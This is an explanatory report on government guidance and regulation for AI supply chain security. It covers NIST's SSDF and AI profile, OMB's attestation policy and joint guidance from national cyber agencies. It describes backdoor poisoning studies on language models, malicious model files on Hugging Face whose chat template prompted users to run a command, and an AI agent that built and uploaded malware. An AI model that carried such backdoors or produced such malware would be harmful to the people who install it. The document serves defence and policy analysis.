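# Government guidance and regulation on AI supply chain security

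## What an AI supply chain is and how governments act on it

An AI supply chain is the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services that a developer uses to build and run an AI system. Few organisations make all of these themselves. A company that sells an AI product usually downloads its model from one source and its software libraries from another, and rents the computers that run them. Anyone who tampers with one of these parts before it reaches the company can affect every product that contains it. AI supply chain security means preventing such tampering, or at least detecting it. Governments in North America, Europe and Asia now issue guidance on it, and some require parts of it by law.

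The list of parts above follows *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). It is the New Zealand edition of guidance that Australia's cybersecurity centre released in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. Policymakers have not settled on one definition of the AI supply chain. In *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) also counts raw materials and manufacturing capacity. Brackett argues that too broad a definition blurs priorities, while one that is too narrow misses risks. The wider definition brings in export controls and chip factories, where the worry is whether a country can get the parts at all. Supply chain security in the narrower sense concerns whether available parts are what their suppliers claim.

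### How an AI system is put together

Helpwell is a fictional firm that sells a customer-support assistant to online shops in the European Union and to one US federal agency. It downloaded a language model and adapted it, because training one from scratch would have cost far more than the firm earns.

That model's developer gathered an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and trained the model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicted the text well. Anyone who has the weight files can copy, alter and share them. Helpwell chose an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, but the developer kept the training data and code private. Helpwell can therefore run and modify the model but cannot inspect its training data, so it would have no direct way to find false or malicious documents that someone had slipped in.

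The weights came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, which held about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026. Helpwell then fine-tuned the model, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller set of examples. These were old support conversations that an outside contractor had cleaned and labelled. The contractor is one more party who could alter the data. The conversations also contain customers' details, and attackers can sometimes make a model output pieces of its training data.

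The model also needs ordinary software around it. Helpwell's engineers use open-source libraries to load the weights, pass customers' questions to the model and look up orders, and each library depends on others that the engineers didn't choose. Any of these libraries may have a security flaw or contain malware. Some attackers publish malicious libraries under names that differ by one letter from popular ones, so that engineers who mistype a name install the malicious version.

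All this runs on graphics processors in a cloud provider's data centre. NCSC-NZ and its partners consider most hardware risks the same as in conventional computing, but add that AI processors have their own drivers and firmware (the low-level software that operates a device), which attackers can also target. A breach at the cloud provider, or a weakness in how it separates its customers, can also expose Helpwell even if Helpwell has made no mistakes itself. Contracts often leave it unclear whether the provider or the customer should have prevented the exposure.

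### Hidden code, altered models and compromised suppliers

To share a model, developers must first save it as a file, a step called serialisation. Some file formats can hold code as well as the model's numerical weights, and that code runs when a user loads the file. Attackers also use the small configuration files that accompany a model. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" model on Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the configuration file pointed to the attacker's code, which ran before the weights loaded if the user had turned on a setting that trusts code from the repository. An AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Hugging Face disabled the repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real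 victim.

A second case from the same week relied on users running a command, rather than on code that runs when a model loads. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public model repository on the site and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. An attacker using the account name Mir2k added a remote-control program for Windows after the last of the weights, where it went unread because programs that load a GGUF file read only the parts listed in its header. The attacker later rewrote the chat template, a short script inside the file that arranges the text of each prompt, so that the model opened its replies with a command for the user to copy and run, which unpacked the hidden program. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and 黃 (2026), in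 *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, put the figure at 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. Downloading a Mir2k model did not by itself infect a computer, since the user still had to run the command. Five in 3.27 million is also a very small share, although the count covers only malicious GGUF files and would have missed the model that JFrog found.

Poisoning is harder to detect, because there is no stray program to find. It means maliciously changing training data or a model to alter how the model behaves. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed in documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A hundred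 such documents did not create a backdoor. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger was present and wrote normally otherwise, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

Poisoned training data can make a model run malicious commands as well as produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents that made up 0.1% of the training text. Written like ordinary technical material, the documents stated that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then put each model through three further stages of training on clean data to turn it into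 an agent that types commands on a computer. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on 10.5%. Poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

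The second study is more troubling for a firm like Helpwell, because a backdoor might survive the firm's own fine-tuning on clean conversations, and a normal quality test would not reveal it. It is less clear how durable backdoors are in general, since Souly and colleagues found that a long run of clean training slowly weakened one of theirs. Both teams used models that are small by 2026 standards, though Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on larger models. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that attackers already poison training data, but they name no incident.

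Attacks through compromised libraries are well documented. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to many different AI models in the same way, and developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week. In early 2026 attackers obtained a publishing credential for it through a compromised security scanner, Trivy, and used the credential to release versions that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the organisation that runs the main repository of Python libraries, the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the newest version. An attacker can also use the stolen keys to publish malicious versions of other libraries, which extends the harm beyond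 the first victims. Similarly, one intrusion at a vendor can reach many customers through a product they already trust.

### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

Much of the policy on these problems rests on two ideas, provenance and integrity. Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who made it and how it was changed. Integrity means that a component has not changed since a stated point, usually its publication. Integrity is much easier to check than provenance.

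The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash beginning 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". It works just as well on a model file of many gigabytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose the developer of Helpwell's model posts the model file's hash on its own website. Helpwell downloads the file from Hugging Face, calculates its hash and compares the two. If someone has swapped the file on Hugging Face, the hashes differ and Helpwell throws the file away. If they match, Helpwell has the file the developer released.

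Suppose an attacker had put 250 poisoned documents on websites from which the developer later collected its training text. The model learns the backdoor during training. The developer, unaware of this, saves the file, calculates the hash and posts it. Helpwell's value matches again because both parties calculated it from the same poisoned file. The comparison rules out a change after publication but cannot reveal earlier tampering. NCSC-NZ and its partners give the same warning in their advice on hashes and signatures.

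The publisher of the Mir2k models was the attacker. A user who had recorded the hash of the first version would have noticed that the file changed when the attacker rewrote the chat template, but the first version already contained the hidden program.

Hashes also fail to protect against an attacker who controls the page that lists them, because the attacker can replace the file and its hash together. A digital signature addresses this with a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Helpwell then depends on the publisher to keep the secret key safe, and the publisher can still unknowingly sign a poisoned file.

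An attestation is a signed statement that a supplier followed stated practices or that a component was made in a stated way. Some attestations are generated by machines. For example, PyPI supports attestations that link a release to the automated process that published it, so users can notice when a new version was published another way. This can expose a release made with a stolen credential, as in the LiteLLM attack, and LiteLLM's maintainers adopted the underlying system afterward. Other attestations are more like sworn declarations, in which a company officer signs a form for a government customer, and their value depends on whether anyone checks them.

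A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's software components and how they depend on one another. An SBOM for AI also describes models, datasets and other AI-specific parts. Such a list would let Helpwell quickly find out whether its assistant contained the bad version of LiteLLM, including as a dependency of another library, but it does not stop an attack.

A complete provenance record would do more than any of these, because it would show every change to a dataset or model since its creation. The agencies say tools for this are still in development.

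### The forms of government action

Giving advice is the mildest action a government can take. For example, Helpwell can ignore some or all of the joint guidance of March 2026 without penalty.

Technical standards are more exact, with requirements that an auditor can test one by one. They are also voluntary, but lawmakers and buyers often give them force. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the relevant law once the Official Journal has cited that standard.

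A government is also a large customer and can set purchasing conditions. The US agency that buys Helpwell's assistant may ask for an attestation or an SBOM before it signs the contract. Helpwell can refuse, but it would lose the sale. These conditions can also affect the software that other customers use, because a vendor that changes its practices for one big customer may find it simpler to change them for everyone.

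Firms must comply with product laws, such as the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, if they want to sell in the market those laws cover. Breaching the main security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Finally, a government can exclude a supplier by barring its own agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from using products from a named company or country. It doesn't need evidence that a particular file is malicious. If a ban covered the developer of Helpwell's base model, Helpwell could lose its US customer even if it had checked the weights carefully.

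### The bodies involved

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes most of the technical guidance. The government founded it in 1901 to oversee measurement, and The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) credits it with setting US standards for data encryption. NIST does not regulate private companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks, can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence service that also helps defend military and intelligence systems and the companies that supply them. Brackett argues that funding troubles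 at CISA and a backlog in NIST's public database of software flaws have made the government less able to deal with AI supply chain risks.

Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", and some offices have new names as a result. On its website, NIST now calls its Center for AI Standards and Innovation the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center's staff examine foreign models for backdoors and help industry write voluntary standards. The NSA's counterpart, which develops and promotes good security practice for AI, appears as the *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

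The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group brings together cybersecurity officials from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It publishes common positions, including on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI, but cannot make binding rules.

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, asks standards bodies to write the harmonised standards that go with them, and enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and fit into many systems. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is an independent organisation whose members include companies, public authorities and research institutes. It is one of three bodies the EU recognises as makers of European standards, and its documents also circulate well outside Europe.

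## From US software rules to NIST's profile for AI models

US guidance on AI components grew out of rules for ordinary software. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers installed the update, including several federal departments. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. Because executive orders bind federal agencies rather than private companies, the order sought to influence suppliers through government purchasing. It directed NIST to set out secure practices for software suppliers, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, to make agencies apply those practices when they bought software.

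NIST could already build on its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), first published in April 2020 (NIST, *Secure Software Development Framework* news page). *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) expanded it after a workshop and more than 150 position papers. The SSDF's four groups of practices cover preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. It describes results, such as keeping unauthorised people away from source code, and lets developers choose the tools.

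OMB turned the framework into a purchasing condition in September 2022. Under its memorandum M-22-18, agencies had to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using certain third-party software. CISA released a standard version, the Common Form, in March 2024. The chief executive or a delegate signed it to confirm that the company developed its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, kept provenance records and checked for vulnerabilities. A company that fell short on a practice could submit a plan to fix the gap. No outside auditor had to check the answers, but knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a crime.

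Helpwell would have had to sign the form for its support assistant, since an AI product is also software. The questions covered code but not training data or model weights. Makers of components built into a product did not need to file separate forms, so the developer of Helpwell's base model would not have had to sign one.

### The order that produced the AI profile, and its revocation

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which covered AI in general, instructed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", a term for large, general models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. NIST held a workshop in January 2024 and published the companion on 26 July 2024 as Special Publication 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST calls it a community profile,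 meaning a version of the SSDF adapted to a particular use.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions he revoked that day, by the count of Baker Tilly, an advisory firm. The profile remained in place. NIST had issued it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes the institute responsible for information security guidelines whoever is president. In January 2025 NIST (2025) described the profile as supporting Executive Order 14110. By April 2026 NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page no longer included that description but still offered the profile as a final publication.

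The profile still relies on the revoked order for definitions. For example, a dual-use foundation model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and either perform well at dangerous tasks or be easy to modify so that it does. This definition has limited effect on the profile's scope, which also includes generative AI of any size. The profile was always voluntary, so the revocation did not release companies from any duty to follow it.

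### How the profile works

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) has three audiences. AI model producers develop their own models, AI system producers build software that uses a model, and AI system acquirers buy products or services that contain AI. Helpwell is a system producer, and its federal customer is an acquirer. Helpwell also fine-tunes its model, which the profile treats as part of model development, so the advice for model producers applies to some of its work.

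Most of the document is a single table of 20 practices. Each practice has a code and one or more tasks, which are the actions needed to carry it out. There are 48 tasks in total. The document adds one practice and six tasks to the general SSDF. Five of the new tasks concern training data or model weights, and the sixth is continuous monitoring of the systems on which developers build models. For ten tasks, NIST added nothing about AI and the general framework applies as it stands, so developers have to read the two documents together.

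NIST gives each task a priority. It rates 21 tasks high, meaning they are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks; 22 medium, meaning they directly support that security; and 5 low, meaning they are useful but generally no more important than most. These priorities are starting points, and each organisation can set its own.

Most tasks have short numbered items specific to AI. Items marked R are recommendations, which an organisation should carry out. Those marked C are considerations, which it should think about carrying out, and those marked N are notes that only add information. PS.1.3.R4, for example, is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.3. A buyer can use these codes in a contract to name the exact items it wants from a supplier, instead of asking for "secure AI".

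These are the tasks that bear most directly on the supply chain:

| Task | Subject | Priority | Relation to SSDF 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.2 | Protecting training, testing and fine-tuning data | High | New |
| PS.1.3 | Protecting weights and configuration parameters | High | New |
| PS.2.1 | Giving buyers a way to check integrity | Medium | Same task, AI items added |
| PS.3.2 | Keeping and sharing provenance data | Medium | Modified |
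| PW.3.1 | Analysing data for poisoning and tampering | High | New |
| PW.3.2 | Tracking where data came from | Medium | New |
| PW.4.4 | Verifying components from other suppliers | High | Same task, AI items added |
| PW.6.1 | Using build tools with security features, including safe serialisation | Low | Same task, AI item added |
| PW.7.2 | Reviewing code and scanning models | High | Same task, AI item added |
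| RV.2.2 | Responding to vulnerabilities, including rollback | High | Same task, AI items added |

### Training data and model weights

An attacker who can modify a developer's stored training data can poison a model without changing any code. Under PS.1.2, developers should continuously monitor the integrity of their training, testing and fine-tuning data. They should also consider storing this data securely for later use, because it can help them find the cause of a flaw in a model.

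For Helpwell, this monitoring would start when the contractor delivers the cleaned support conversations, so it would show later changes but not any the contractor had already made. Practice PW.3 addresses that gap. Before training, developers should verify the data's integrity and, when known, its provenance. They should then look for signs of poisoning with methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and consider having a person examine the data. The practice also includes a medium-priority task, PW.3.3, to add adversarial samples (inputs designed to mislead a model) to the training and testing data to make the model more resistant to attacks.

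These methods may not catch much. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues disguised theirs as ordinary technical material. A filter tuned to find odd documents could miss both, and nobody can read billions of pages. Human review is more practical for Helpwell's much smaller fine-tuning set.

PW.3 can also cause confusion because its meaning depends on the document. An early version of the SSDF used the number for checking third-party software. NIST retired the number in 2021, when it moved those tasks elsewhere, and the AI profile later reused it for training data. A contract that cites "PW.3" should therefore also name the document.

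The advice on weights is more demanding. Under PS.1.3, developers should keep weights apart from training data, limit access to people and programs that need it, and monitor the integrity of the files. For closed models, they should also monitor confidentiality, which means watching for theft. Further protections should match the risk. Booth and colleagues suggest encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by several people for an action, and air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Under a related task, PS.1.1, they recommend allowing only indirect access to weights and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access.

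That last suggestion makes sense for a company whose weights are worth billions of dollars. Open-weight models don't need their weights kept secret, but tampering is still a danger. If an intruder swaps the developer's file just before publication, everyone who downloads the model gets the altered version.

### Releasing a model and using someone else's

Under PS.2.1, a developer that publishes a model should provide hashes or digital signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and should sign later changes. These would let Helpwell confirm that its download matches the release. NIST ranks the task as medium priority, although much of what a buyer can check for itself depends on it.

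Under PS.3.2, the developer should track the provenance of the model, its components and its derivatives, including the software libraries and the sequence of automated steps used to build it. Disclosing where the training data came from is only a consideration, so the developer of Helpwell's base model could keep those sources private and still follow every recommendation under this task.

Under PW.4.4, a high priority, organisations should verify the integrity, provenance and security of any AI component they acquire before using it. They should also scan and thoroughly test it. The listed components include models, datasets, configuration parameters, reward models (which score a model's answers during training) and adaptation layers (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to a new job). Configuration belongs on the list because the fake Llama model that JFrog found used its configuration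 file to start the attack.

A neighbouring item encourages developers to consider using an existing model instead of creating a new one. In ordinary software, reusing a well-tested component is often safer than writing a new one, which may introduce new mistakes. The same reasoning applies to AI only if somebody has tested the model, and the many users of a popular model may all assume that someone else has.

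PW.7.2 calls for scanning all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. Scanners can find a stray program in a model file or a known malicious pattern in the accompanying code. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it is spread through the same numbers that make the model work. Booth and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that some models are so complex that they are hard to inspect thoroughly, but they list backdoors alongside malware as though one kind of scan could detect both.

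It is harder to explain why the profile makes safe serialisation a consideration under PW.6.1, a low-priority task. A file format that holds only numbers removes the danger of code that runs on loading, and it has few drawbacks. Serialisation was probably put there because PW.6.1 was originally about compilers, the programs that turn source code into software, and it happened to fit. A company that worked through the high priorities first could reach it late or never. The company might still catch a malicious file through the scans in PW.4.4 and PW.7.2, but avoiding a format that can carry code is more dependable than searching each file for harmful code.

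RV.2.2 covers what to do when these measures fail. Organisations should decide in advance when they would stop using a model and when they would return to an earlier version. They should account for the time and money needed to rebuild a model, and consider being ready to shut it off at any moment and carry on by other means. For Helpwell, that might mean sending customers to human staff. Rolling back works well if an attacker altered the newest release, but it doesn't remove a backdoor introduced during the original training, because every earlier version of Helpwell's assistant contains the same base model.

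### What the profile leaves out

The profile covers development, from collecting data to integrating a finished model into software. Deployment and operation are out of scope, as is most data governance beyond security. Helpwell would find little in it about separating its customers in a rented data centre or monitoring the live assistant for an attack. The profile also covers only cybersecurity and leaves privacy, copyright and bias to other NIST documents.

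The profile lets organisations choose the tasks that suit their risks and budgets, and adapt or omit individual items. Booth and colleagues describe it as "not a checklist to follow". This flexibility is sensible for a document meant for both two-person start-ups and companies training the largest models, but it makes claims of compliance hard to interpret. Two companies could both say they follow SP 800-218A while having few practices in common. The profile also describes what to achieve but not how, though NIST was considering adding implementation examples in a later version.

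Booth and colleagues are unusually direct about the limits of tracking provenance. Under PW.3.2, developers track the origin of their data "when known" and record which data have no known origin, because verification is not always possible. Developers can also keep an exact history of source code, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and Booth and colleagues accept that developers cannot fully track everything that happens in between. They advise developers to apply secure practices as far as possible and document what those practices do not cover. A supplier that followed this advice would give its customers a list of gaps as well as assurances, which would be more informative than a general promise of security.

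A contract is the strongest way to enforce the profile. Booth and colleagues suggest that an acquirer agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest to having done it. Helpwell's federal customer could demand such an agreement from Helpwell. But Helpwell has much less leverage over the developer of a free model, since their only contract may be a licence.

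NIST has worked on the missing subject of deployment in two other projects. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular technology. NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Federal agencies already have to choose protections for their own systems from the catalogue, so an overlay could affect their daily practice more easily than a separate voluntary profile.

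The other project is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The supply chain falls mainly under the first of these. The profile is for any organisation that has to manage the risks of AI, including one that only buys it, whereas SP 800-218A is for people who build models and products.

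### A revised framework and the end of compulsory attestation

On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden tried to strengthen the attestation system with Executive Order 14144. It included plans to have the government validate suppliers' attestations and to add attestation to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Trump initially left the order in place, but on 6 June 2025 he signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation’s Cybersecurity*, which removed the subsections containing those plans. The law firm Alston & Bird saw continuity with earlier administrations' goals but a narrower role for the federal government. The 2022 duty to collect forms remained for the time being because it came from OMB's memorandum, not Executive Order 14144.

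Trump kept the framework itself and, in the same order, told NIST to update it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), published as a draft on 17 December 2025, adds two practices. PO.6 covers continuous improvement, such as adding tools that scan suppliers' files for malicious content. PS.4 says developers should make updates reliable by testing them, releasing them in stages, providing a way to undo them and preferably letting customers control when they install them. The draft also drops the appendix that linked the SSDF to Executive Order 14028.

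Neither new practice is specific to AI, but PS.4 is relevant to it. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours, so a customer that controlled its updates and waited a day to install them would have avoided the malicious versions. A new example under PW.4.4 also recommends checking regularly whether a third-party library has changed owners, which could matter for AI libraries that a volunteer hands over to a stranger.

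NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026 but missed that date. Its SSDF page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as the final version, and its page about the order still showed the December draft at the end of May. The AI profile builds on version 1.1, so it has no AI-specific advice for the two new practices.

OMB ended the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026, while comments on the draft were still open. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) rescinded M-22-18 and its companion memorandum, M-23-16. Vought called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that the policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware.

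Under the new memorandum, M-26-05, each agency head remains responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their risks. They may continue to use the attestation form and may also write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, such a contract should cover the software running in production. Vought cited a draft of the minimum contents of an SBOM, which CISA finalised in July 2026.

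Helpwell's federal customer can now ask for the old form, a different statement, an SBOM or none of these. It could also ask for particular items from the AI profile, although Vought's list of optional resources names SP 800-218 "and associated appendices" and does not mention SP 800-218A by number. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), CISA has since advised agencies to evaluate "open source" AI systems differently from open-source software. An agency can read all of an open-source program's code but may know nothing about the data used to train an open-weight model.

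### One form for everyone or a choice for each agency

Supporters of a compulsory form can argue that it gives the government more bargaining power. A small agency that buys a few subscriptions has little leverage over a large AI company, while a rule for all agencies puts the company's entire federal business at stake. A common form also saves suppliers work because they prepare only one set of answers. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, contrasts the earlier government-wide standard with an approach in which requirements may vary by agency. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reflects the same concern in its title. For a firm of Helpwell's size, answering five agencies' separate questionnaires could be more work than completing the common form, which Vought abolished as burdensome.

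The signature also has some value, because an executive who risks prosecution for a false statement has a reason to check with the engineers before signing. A company that finds a gap while preparing the statement can then fix it.

Vought argues that there is "no universal, one-size-fits-all method" of securing software. An agency that uses an AI model to sort public comments faces different risks from one that uses a model to help run a power grid, and a single form is likely to require too much of one or too little of the other. Agencies also had a reason to treat a signed form as sufficient, even though it recorded what a company said about its practices and did not test the product. A company could have signed it truthfully and still shipped a compromised version of LiteLLM. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the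 law firm Wiley, also notes that the attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors.

There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Vought's memorandum contains no figures on what the forms cost or whether they improved security. The Common Form had existed for less than two years when he made it optional, which left little time to detect any effect on breaches. The objection about hardware is fair, but OMB could have met it by extending the form to hardware instead of withdrawing the requirement.

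AI strengthens the case for discretion in one respect. No company that trains on a large part of the public web can honestly attest to the full provenance of its data. If a form required this, suppliers would submit either false statements or long lists of exceptions. Other practices are much easier to attest to and check. An agency can find out in minutes whether a supplier signs its model files, publishes their hashes and uses a format that cannot carry code. A government-wide requirement limited to those points would be easy for suppliers to meet and would avoid the main objections to the old form. Under M-26-05, each agency may set such a requirement for itself, but it needs staff who know enough about AI models to do so.

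## Joint advice from national cybersecurity agencies

Since 2023, national cybersecurity agencies have jointly published non-binding advice on AI security. A US agency that now has to write its own security requirements for AI can borrow from it. The advice is meant for companies as well as governments, so Helpwell could also use it to question its suppliers.

### From general guidelines to a paper on the supply chain

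The series began in November 2023 with *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published with agencies from 16 other countries. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), the intelligence agency that includes Australia's cybersecurity centre, also put it on its own website. The guidelines' main recommendation on the supply chain was that the supplier of each AI component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain, because customers usually can't see inside the components they use and often lack the expertise to judge them. A supplier that cannot remove a risk should tell its customers about it and explain how to use the component safely.

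The guidelines also say that another party's model or weights should be treated as untrusted code, scanned, and isolated on import. Most later advice builds on this rule. Developers should compute hashes or signatures for model files and datasets as soon as training ends, so that an intruder has less time to alter a file unnoticed.

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), co-written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, is for organisations that run somebody else's model themselves. Helpwell is close to the intended reader, but the online shops that subscribe to its assistant are not. The agencies advise staff to inspect a new model in a separate, secure zone before putting it into the company's main network. They recommend using scanners made for AI "if and when available", as few existed in April 2024. They also advise keeping a hash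 and an encrypted copy of each release in tamper-proof storage, and repeating the full set of tests with every change of version.

In May 2025 most of the same agencies published guidance on training data. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the most concrete document in the series because it distinguishes public datasets by how their makers assemble them. Some datasets are only lists of links to images or pages on other people's websites. If a website's owner lets the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and change what the link delivers. The agencies estimate that buying enough lapsed domains to poison such a dataset would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. Curators can prevent much of this problem by recording a hash of each item when they add it to the list, so that anyone who later downloads the dataset can discard the items that no longer match.

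Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes a copy of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages shortly beforehand so that the copy includes the edits before volunteers undo them. Analysts estimated that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying the pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

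Text scraped from the open web is the hardest to protect, because it has no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies advise developers to rely on material that appears on many separate sites, and advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use scraped text at all. Followed strictly, this advice would keep most small firms from training a language model on web text, though they could still download a model that someone else had trained on it. The agencies recommend asking the developer of such a model to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. Limiting the certificate to known compromises makes it easier for developers to sign honestly, but also lets them sign after barely checking their data.

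In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate published its own short paper covering each component of the AI supply chain in turn, which none of the earlier documents had done. Those documents had concentrated on data and models, and the paper added software libraries, hardware and outside services.

### What changed in March 2026

Australia reissued its paper in March 2026 as joint guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* names agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as partners. They "co-sealed" the guide, meaning they put their names to a document another agency had led. The NSA signed for the United States. CISA, which had helped write all three earlier joint documents, is not listed.

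According to the agencies' change log, the guide keeps much the same structure and adds four parts. These cover assessing supply chain integrity, revising risk management for AI, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing model performance.

The log omits some of the more interesting edits. The new version adds advice to keep a registry of approved model versions and drops several survey figures. In October the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that about 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak and around 25% had been victims of data poisoning. The March version replaces the first figure with "the majority" and the second with "several organisations". Neither version names the surveys. The vaguer wording is probably wise, since a firm whose base model contained a backdoor would often have no way of knowing, and a survey would then miss it.

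The agencies also became more cautious about tools. The October paper described scanners for malware hidden in model weights as proven against certain methods, but the March guide tells users to assess a tool's effectiveness before relying on it.

### Ten risks and two catalogues of attacks

For each risk, the guide includes a question that an organisation can ask a supplier or its own engineers. The table paraphrases these questions.

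| Component | Risk | Question | NIST entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Low quality or bias | Where does the data come from, and what keeps it accurate? | None |
| Data | Poisoning | How do you know that nobody has tampered with it? | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 |
| Data | Exposure of training data | What would limit the damage? | .031 to .034, .037, .038 |
| Model | Malicious code added when saving | How do you verify a saved model? | Part of .05 |
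| Model | Poisoning | How do you know that nobody has altered it? | .011, .026, .051 |
| Model | Malware hidden in weights or metadata | How do you check for it? | Part of .05 |
| Model | Inputs designed to fool it | How does the design cope with unusual inputs? | .022, .025 |
| Software | Weak or malicious libraries | How do you keep them from adding vulnerabilities? | None |
| Hardware | Flaws in drivers and firmware | How do you limit what an attacker can reach? | None |
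| Outside services | A supplier's poor security | How do you avoid inheriting it? | None |

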